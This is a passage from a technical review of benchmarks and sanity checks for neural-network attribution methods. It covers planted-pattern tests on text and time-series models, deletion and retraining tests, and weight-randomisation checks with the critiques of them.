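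| LRP, signal-take-all | 82 | 79 | 85 | 89 | 90 | 86 | 91 |
| DeepLIFT, gates as weights | 82 | 78 | 84 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 91 |
| Gradient×input | 79 | 59 | 72 | 89 | 81 | 73 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 81 | 60 | 68 | 89 | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| Length of the gradient vector | 45 | 25 | 33 | 79 | 48 | 63 | 19 |
| Occlusion, one word | 78 | 60 | 77 | 82 | 91 | 86 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 85 | 83 | 86 | 89 | 62 | 67 | 63 |
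| Random word | 20 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Word just before the verb | – | – | – | – | 66 | 66 | 67 |

The choice of method mattered much more for the LSTM than for the convolutional network. Scores for all the methods tested on newsgroup topics ranged from 25% to 83% on the LSTM but only from 70% to 90% on the convolutional network. Five of the methods in the table scored 89% on the convolutional network, which is unsurprising because LRP nearly reduces to gradient×input in a network of ReLUs and max pooling.

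Integrated gradients should have handled saturated units in the LSTM, but it performed barely better than gradient×input in topic classification. Poerner and colleagues suspect that they used too few points along the path (50), which fits the earlier example of an output that rises within a tiny part of the path.

The best method also depended on the task. LIMSSE did best or tied for best on topics, where a short phrase is usually enough to identify the answer. On verbs, it did about as well as always choosing the last word, because a six-word fragment often cannot contain both the subject and the end of the sentence.

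Poerner and colleagues also examined sentences where the network predicted the wrong verb form. The highest-scoring word in these sentences should be a noun that matches the incorrect verb in number, since such a noun may have caused the error. LRP scored such a noun highest in 52% to 63% of cases, compared with 12% to 13% for a randomly chosen word. This part of the test is especially useful because the expected answer depends on the network's mistake rather than on correct grammar.

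The planted answers are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb although it is not a noun. A method that correctly credited "few" would lose a point. Poerner and colleagues argue that the scores are still valid for comparing methods, which is true if such cases affect all methods about equally. The gap of about 20 points between LRP and gradient×input on newsgroup topics in the LSTM is probably too large to be caused by these errors, but differences of two or three points are less meaningful. The tests also use only the top word, so they cannot show whether a method divided the rest of the output sensibly.

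### The 2020 time-series benchmark

Attribution for a time series with many features must identify which features matter at which time steps, which takes more detail than picking out the most important word in a text. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended the synthetic boxes from their work on vanishing saliency to 70 datasets. Most series had 50 features and 50 time steps. The informative values either formed a large or small block, fixed or moving, or were confined to a few features or a few time steps.

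The benchmark covered a standard LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which applies convolutions along the time axis. The main results include only networks with accuracy above 95%. This avoids the problem in the earlier study, where the LSTM had not learned to use some of the boxes.

Ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values, often found the right time steps, but within those steps they tended to give high scores to almost every feature, informative or not. The architecture affected the results more than the attribution method did. On the LSTM, deleting the inputs a method ranked highest lowered accuracy in much the same way as deleting inputs in random order.

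Maps for the same data were clearer when an ordinary convolutional network processed each series as an image. Maps were also clear when the temporal convolutional network received a handwritten digit as a single feature over 784 steps, but less clear with two features over 392 steps. Ismail and colleagues conclude that attribution methods fail when features and time are mixed, but they do not identify the exact mechanism.

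Weight sharing may be part of the explanation. In a simple recurrent network, the gradient for feature $i$ at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \sum_h W_{hi}\,\delta_{h,t}$$

where $\delta_{h,t}$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the input sum of hidden unit $h$ at that step. The weights $W_{hi}$ are the same at every step. If the network is sensitive to step $t$, the values $\delta_{h,t}$ are large, and every feature with sizeable weights tends to get a large gradient. In an image network, a filter covers only a few neighbouring features at a time, so the sensitivity can differ from one feature to the next.

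### Temporal saliency rescaling

To separate the two dimensions, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which works with any attribution method. Let $R(X)$ be the attribution map for a series $X$. The procedure masks all features at step $t$ and adds up how much the whole map changes:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X_{\text{without } t})\big|$$

If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the procedure masks the features one at a time and measures the change in the map again. A feature's final score at a step is the product of the two changes.

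The published table gives results for the temporal convolutional network on two datasets. Its main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Box in the middle | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling improved the maps, but they remained far from perfect. The method also takes much more computation. For a 50-by-50 series, it needs about 2,550 attribution maps if every step passes the threshold and about 300 if a tenth of the steps do. A version that masks each step and each feature only once needs about 100.

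The rescaled scores are no longer contributions. In the linear recurrence from earlier sections, the gradient is the same for every input sequence, so masking a step does not change it, and rescaling it gives every input a score of zero. With one feature per step, rescaling gradient×input squares each change, so the correct contributions of 2, 1 and 6 become 4, 1 and 36, which preserves their ranking but not their proportions.

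*WinTSR* (2024) introduces a version that works with windows of time and handles both regression and classification. It criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on simple LSTMs and GRUs. Its software covers more than 20 recent time-series models, including three foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses. The software makes comparisons across architectures easier, but it doesn't help determine which inputs a network used.

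### Deletion with and without retraining

Deletion tests need no planted answer, so they work on real data. Their main weakness, which occlusion shares, is that the output may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Poerner and colleagues avoided deletion partly because it breaks a sentence's grammar.

In their synthetic benchmark, Ismail and colleagues replaced deleted values with new ones from the original noise process. Each replacement was realistic by itself, but a series with half its pattern erased still differed from the training data, in which every series contained a complete pattern. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy also had the lowest precision and recall. A large fall in accuracy in a deletion test is therefore weak evidence that a method found the planted pattern.

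There are also several ways to delete inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction after removing the top inputs, from sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those inputs. Suppose that $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, both inputs are 1, and a method ranks $x_1$ first. The output stays at 1 whether we keep only $x_1$ or remove only $x_1$, so the same choice looks perfect on sufficiency and worthless on comprehensiveness. Removing inputs together can also hide large contributions of opposite sign, as the TIMING experiments showed.

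Retraining is meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure called ROAR in 2018, in which the experimenter removes the top-ranked inputs from the data and trains a new network from scratch. The gaps are then a normal part of the data, so a loss of accuracy indicates that useful information is gone.

However, the retrained network may use different information from the original one. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution assigns the whole prediction to the first sensor. Deleting that sensor's readings without retraining changes the output, which supports the attribution. After retraining, the network can use the second sensor instead, so accuracy stays the same and the correct attribution appears to be wrong. Neighbouring pixels and successive measurements often duplicate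 each other's information.

The gaps can also carry information. If an attribution method selects pixels along an object's outline for removal, a retrained network may recognise the object from the shape of the gap. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly in ROAR, worse than random removal. This does not show that both methods misdescribed the original network, because retraining measures how much useful information remains in the data, while deletion without retraining measures how the original network responds to an altered input.

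### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network instead of the input. If an attribution map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. A network trained this way can memorise its training examples but cannot learn a real connection between images and classes.

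The experiments used image classifiers, including Inception v3. Randomising the weights substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, so these methods passed. It barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM. Sixt and colleagues later found a code error that had kept some of the guided-backpropagation maps identical. But the method still failed their own test, because its maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

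For gradient×input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute scores were still similar to the originals. But the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

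For example, if the input is $(9, 3, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1, 2)$, gradient×input gives 4.5, −3 and 0. Replacing the gradient with a random one, $(-0.8, 1, -1.5)$, gives −7.2, 3 and 0. Both non-zero products change sign, but the order of the absolute values stays the same because the input values dominate the products. A map of absolute values will therefore often resemble the input image, whatever the network has learned.

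Convolution can have a similar effect without any multiplication by the input. Take an arbitrary filter with weights $(2, -1)$, follow it with a ReLU, and add up the results over all positions. For the input $(1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5)$, the gradient is

$$(2,\ 1,\ 1,\ -1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1,\ -1)$$

Apart from the two ends, the gradient is 1 everywhere except around the input's jump from 1 to 5, where an inactive ReLU changes it on both sides. Adebayo and colleagues observed the same effect in a one-layer network with a random filter, whose maps looked like the output of an edge detector. A sharp outline in a map is therefore poor evidence that a trained network relied on the object's shape.

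### Why some backward rules ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found that many other backward rules also fail the randomisation test, including the positive-only LRP rule. They traced the failure to repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries.

Suppose each layer has two neurons. The rule passes 70% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second. It passes 40% of the second neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second.

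| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the two explanations are almost the same, and conservation holds throughout. In general, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, the same pattern $c$ at a different scale. The last layer determines the prediction, but it can then change only the map's overall scale.

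Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed 3 units to one neuron below and −2 to the other, the difference between the two explanations would grow fivefold at each layer. This growth also makes the map noisier, so damping it to get a smooth map can remove the information about which class the map explains.

On VGG-16, the positive-only maps for the two classes in a picture of a cat and a dog were nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how similar the results became. For most of the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient×input in these networks. In the version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues analysed, positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When the researchers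 blocked this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

Epsilon-plus, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, helped only partly. On VGG-16, the upper layers could change which broad regions had high scores but not the details within them. On ResNet50, the convergence remained.

The same argument applies to recurrent networks, because unrolling adds a matrix for every time step. A positive-only rule could therefore make the scores of early inputs almost independent of the class. Sixt and colleagues did not measure this for LSTMs or GRUs. The usual LRP method for LSTMs is partly protected because its epsilon rule keeps negative shares, and because relevance in the cell state passes from each component to the same component at the previous step, without mixing.

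### The limits of randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that explanations should respond to the network's weights but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when the weights are randomized. Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP, which does poorly in such rankings.

Their simplest objection is that a method returning random noise would get the best score, because it would appear highly sensitive to the weights. The usual measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, depends on their covariance, which is close to zero for unrelated random maps. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

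Another objection is that randomising some layers can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. ResNet has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate explanation should also stay similar.

Even without skip connections, inputs that strongly activate the lower layers tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that one group of activations contributes more than another to a neuron with random weights. If the groups have the same number of activations but one group's are ten times larger, the group with smaller activations has only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

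Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a deletion test that replaced image regions with blurred copies. In the deletion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. This order was reversed in the randomisation test. The researchers recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all.

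This advice is sound, but it does not answer every objection to positive-only rules. The cat and dog maps both come from the intact trained network, so damage from randomisation cannot explain why they are alike. These rules could also achieve their good deletion results without being sensitive to the class, because most ImageNet pictures contain one main object, and a method that always finds it will do well even if it ignores the last layer.

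Later evidence was also mixed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that DeepLIFT's attributions change when the model's weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, so a failure can depend on the data as well as the method.

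*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that modified backward rules show the input information a network uses rather than score the inputs. The resulting maps can still help find a suspicious feature, such as the copyright tag in the horse pictures. But they cannot show how much the feature added to one class score, which is what "contribution" usually means.

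### Whether the tests agree

Rankings from different tests often conflict. LRP and DeepLIFT did well in the experiments by Poerner and colleagues, but both did worse than occlusion and gradient×input when Ancona and colleagues deleted words from the input to an LSTM. Much of this conflict may arise because the two groups treated gates differently, so a ranking for "LRP on LSTMs" means little unless the gate rule is specified.

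In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues applied two tests to the same attributions, so different implementations cannot explain their results. They planted a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend at a random place in a noisy series of 150 steps. The two classes had the same type of pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and the attribution methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

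One test measured how well the scores located the planted pattern. The other compared deleting the highest-scoring steps first with deleting the lowest-scoring steps first. Attributions for class 1 located the pattern better on seven of the eight datasets, but attributions for class 0 did better in the deletion test on six. For individual series, the average correlation between the two results ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

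Neither test is clearly the right one. Baer and colleagues note that a network may recognise a level shift from its edges, so an accurate map would miss most of the planted window. On the dataset with pulses of different strength, InceptionTime was right 72% of the time and ResNet 90%. Yet the gradient located the pulse much better on InceptionTime. On a scale where 0 matches random attributions and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.57 and 0.75 for the two classes, compared with 0.24 and 0.31 on ResNet. Telling the classes apart also required measuring the pulse's strength, so locating the pulse was evidently not the same as finding what made a prediction accurate.

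Because results differ between classes, a method can also score well on average because it works well for one class, and a change in the mix of classes could alter its rank. The study covers only simple series with one feature and no recurrent network, but it shows that the two kinds of test can disagree even when the data contain a single known pattern.
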